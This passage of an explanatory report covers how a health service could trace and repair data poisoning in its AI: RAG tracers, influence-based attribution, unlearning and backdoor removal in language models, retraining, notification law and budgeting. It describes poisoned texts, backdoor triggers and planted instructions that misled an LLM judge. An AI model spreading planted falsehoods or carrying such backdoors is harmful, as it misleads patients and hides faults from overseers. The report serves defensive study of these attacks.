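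A wrong answer that came from the index is fairly easy to trace. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that sends the user's question and the wrong answer to tracing software. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracer called RAGOrigin. It ranks texts by their similarity to the question and gives them to the model five at a time, until enough groups fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each examined text on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. It divides the scores into two clusters and treats the texts in the higher-scoring cluster as poison.

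Like activation clustering, that last step produces a group of suspects even if the wrong answer had an innocent cause. Zhang, Xin and colleagues treat whether poisoning caused the answer as a separate question, so triage has to come first.

An error in the weights is harder to trace, because all 1 million documents helped to shape them. The direct test would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which would take 1 million training runs. Training data attribution estimates the result instead, often from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how training on a text would change the model. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for a training document and *g*(*t*) is the gradient for the wrong answer, an influence function estimates the document's effect as

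influence(*z*, *t*) ≈ *g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)

*H* describes how the loss curves around the model's current weights. Calculating the inverse of *H* is impractical for a large model, so many methods leave the inverse out. The score is then high when training on the document would move the weights in the same direction as training on the wrong answer.

These estimates have a poor record of tracing poisoned data. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even an advanced version couldn't reliably link a poisoned result to particular parts of the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, had more success with RepT, which uses the model's internal representation of a text instead of the model's weights. RepT records the representation at the end of the prompt and how it would have to change to make the response's first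 token more likely. It then looks for training examples whose records are similar to the record for the wrong answer.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradients practical to use on a large dataset by compressing them and using only the last four blocks of the network. They tested their method, SimpleLoRIF, on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

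| Method | Data | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | Databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts | Missed under 1% of the poison; wrongly flagged at most 3% of the good texts it examined | About 2 seconds on eight GPUs, and under $0.001, per wrong answer |
| Influence function | 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 with a backdoor | 4% to 6% of its top 250 suspects were poisoned, about the same as chance | 20 hours in a similar test |
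| RepT | The same 5,000 examples | Over 99% of its top 250 suspects were poisoned | 22 minutes in a similar test |
| SimpleLoRIF | 12,000 code examples for accuracy; 939,343 mixed examples for speed | AUROC of 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for another | About an hour on eight GPUs for the larger set |

RepT also did well in a test that resembles the painkiller case. Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 examples containing a false fact with 900 good ones, and between 88% and 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked as most suspicious were false. But a tenth of that training set was poisoned, compared with 60 articles in the service's 1 million. RepT needs a prompt and a response, which web articles don't have, so the engineers would have to adapt it. If its running time grew in proportion to the data, 1 million documents would take about three days.

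An AUROC of 0.604 is not much better than guessing. Such a ranking can help people decide what to read, but it is too unreliable to decide which documents to delete. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence scores in this limited way, keeping the top 20% of training examples for a second check of their meaning. For the service, that would leave 200,000 documents to check.

The engineers can search for the painkiller's name. Only 100 documents give a dosing interval, and a pharmacist could read them all in a day or two. Attribution is worth the effort when nobody knows which words to search for, as with a backdoor that somebody has observed but can't explain.

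### Removing pages and training on clean data

Removing pages from an index works well if the tracer finds them. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues removed the texts that RAGOrigin had identified, each of the nine attacks in their main tests succeeded at most 1% of the time. An earlier tracer, RAGForensics, did almost as well on attacks that planted a false answer. But with RAGForensics, attacks that made the model refuse to answer still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time, because instructions in the planted texts misled the language model it used as a judge. The service also has to delete copies of each page from stored answers and assistants' notes, and block the page so that the crawler doesn't add it again.

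If a model has already been trained on poisoned data, the simplest repair is to continue training it on clean data. This works better against general damage than against a targeted attack. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried it on a photo classifier whose accuracy had fallen to 69.6% after training on 1,250 poisoned photos. Further training on the clean photos raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% they got by retraining from scratch. It typically failed to remove poison aimed at particular photos.

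Training on clean data may leave a backdoor intact, because the data doesn't contain the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored language models for 20 more steps on clean text, and the backdoors still worked. In the earlier experiments, much longer clean training gradually weakened one backdoor and barely affected another. The painkiller error has no trigger, so correct dosing pages would at least contradict it directly, though none of these experiments tested that.

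### Can a model unlearn poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to cancel the effect of chosen data on a model without full retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across the attacks, and in one test at least two left a photo classifier no more accurate than guessing.

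They offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same amount of ordinary data. The required change is also almost perpendicular to the one that training on clean data produces, so such training does little to remove the poison. *MUBox* (2025) similarly found that success in removing poison varied greatly with the type of poisoning, even when the model's owner had identified the poison.

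More recent results are better, at least for backdoors. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the defender no longer has the training data but can make a few samples with the same kind of corruption. They fine-tune the model on those samples to learn how the corruption changes its weights, then move the weights the other way:

repaired weights = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

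Here θ is the poisoned model, θ′ is the same model after training on the corrupted samples, and α sets the size of the correction. The correction nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the defender has to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

A defender who doesn't know what triggers a backdoor can install a second, harmless one and then remove it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues tried this in 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026). Installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's response instead. After they removed the second backdoor, the attacker's worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The repaired model they examined behaved normally again but still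 contained traces of the original trigger.

Bouger and colleagues found that this effect depends on the kind of backdoor. In one 8-billion-parameter model, removing a backdoor that switched the language to German also disabled one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other kinds. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't predict whether removing a different backdoor will disable it, so the method is better as an extra precaution than as proof that the model is repaired.

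### Retraining on data that may still be poisoned

Retraining from scratch removes everything the old model learned, but the new model will learn from any poison left in the training set. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that this can bring back a backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that retraining is therefore not the gold standard when people have identified only some of the bad data.

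If the engineers find 45 of the 60 false painkiller articles and retrain, 15 remain alongside the 40 correct documents, and the simple formula used earlier predicts that the model will give the wrong answer 27% of the time (15/55). If an attacker had planted 1,000 backdoor documents and the engineers found 750, the remaining 250 would be as many as were enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

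It is safer to retrain on a snapshot from before the first known poisoned document, then check newer documents before adding them. But the snapshot may contain poison too, because, according to Hershkovitz, poison can lie dormant until a crisis or a trigger activates it. He advises organisations to prepare to operate without being sure that their data is clean.

### Four incidents at the service

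The times in this table are invented estimates for a small team with snapshots and logs.

| Incident | First action | Time needed | Evidence that the repair succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned index page | Remove the page and block its owner | Minutes to remove; a day to look for related pages | No wrong interval in 300 answers, and the page stays out after the next refresh |
| Poisoned training set | Stop dosing answers about the drug | Minutes to stop; days to trace; weeks to retrain | No wrong interval in 300 answers with retrieval switched off; other high-risk drugs also pass |
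| Fraudulent voice call | Restore the earlier medication note and call the doctor on a known number | Under an hour if the doctor answers | The doctor and patient confirm the note; staff have checked other recent changes made by phone |
| Vanished government dataset | Stop the index from deleting its copy | Minutes with a copy; weeks, or never, for new figures | The copy matches its saved hash, and another source supplies current figures |

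Showing that a repair worked takes many more questions than finding the fault. A model that still gave the wrong interval in 1% of its answers would have about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. If a backdoor has an unknown trigger, no number of ordinary questions can show that it is gone.

### Who needs to know?

The service should first tell the people who may have acted on a false answer. Its logs should show which callers asked about the painkiller, although it may have no way to reach anonymous ones. It should also warn the websites that host the false articles and other services that may have collected them, because the articles will keep circulating after the service is repaired.

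Legal duties depend on the type of harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an unauthorised change to a patient's medication note is a personal data breach. The service has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must also tell the patient if the risk is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a narrower duty, so staff should check the rule in force. The painkiller articles contain no personal data, so these duties don't apply to them.

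The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers many healthcare providers and public bodies. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the integrity or authenticity of data, so poisoning may qualify if it causes considerable harm. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report deaths and serious harm to health, normally within 15 days, but the EU has delayed the main duties for such systems. None of these rules clearly covers a ministry that withdraws a table it has published.

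### Deciding what to spend without knowing the risk

Public databases record some of these events but can't show how often they happen. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to incidents in two of these databases, the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In one entry, Microsoft revoked an access token and investigated after its researchers accidentally exposed internal data. In another, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority.

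Both databases rely heavily on news reports, so an incident usually has to become public before it can appear in them. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoning may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, and victims can't report an attack they never notice. The databases also don't count systems that weren't attacked, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of attacks.

An invented budget shows why the rate matters. Suppose a serious poisoning incident would cost the health service €2 million, and screening that costs €50,000 a year would halve the chance of one. The screening pays for itself if that chance is above 5% a year:

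€2 million × 5% × ½ = €50,000

After five years without a known attack, the service could rule out only an annual chance of attack above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. If 100 similar services pooled five such years each, they could rule out anything above 0.6%, and the screening would look like a waste of money. But if they would notice only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 6%, and they still couldn't tell whether the screening is worth buying.

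Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where leading AI developers and security agencies share information about threats. This would help organisations pool information about attacks, but it would not help with attacks that nobody notices. A small health service also might not be a member.

Until better figures exist, the service can start with measures that also help after honest mistakes, such as snapshots, retrieval logs and a switch that turns off dosing answers. *AI Security Priorities* ranks work on incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. *SoK* recommends regular drills. The service could run one by planting a false page in a private copy of the index and timing how long staff take to find it.
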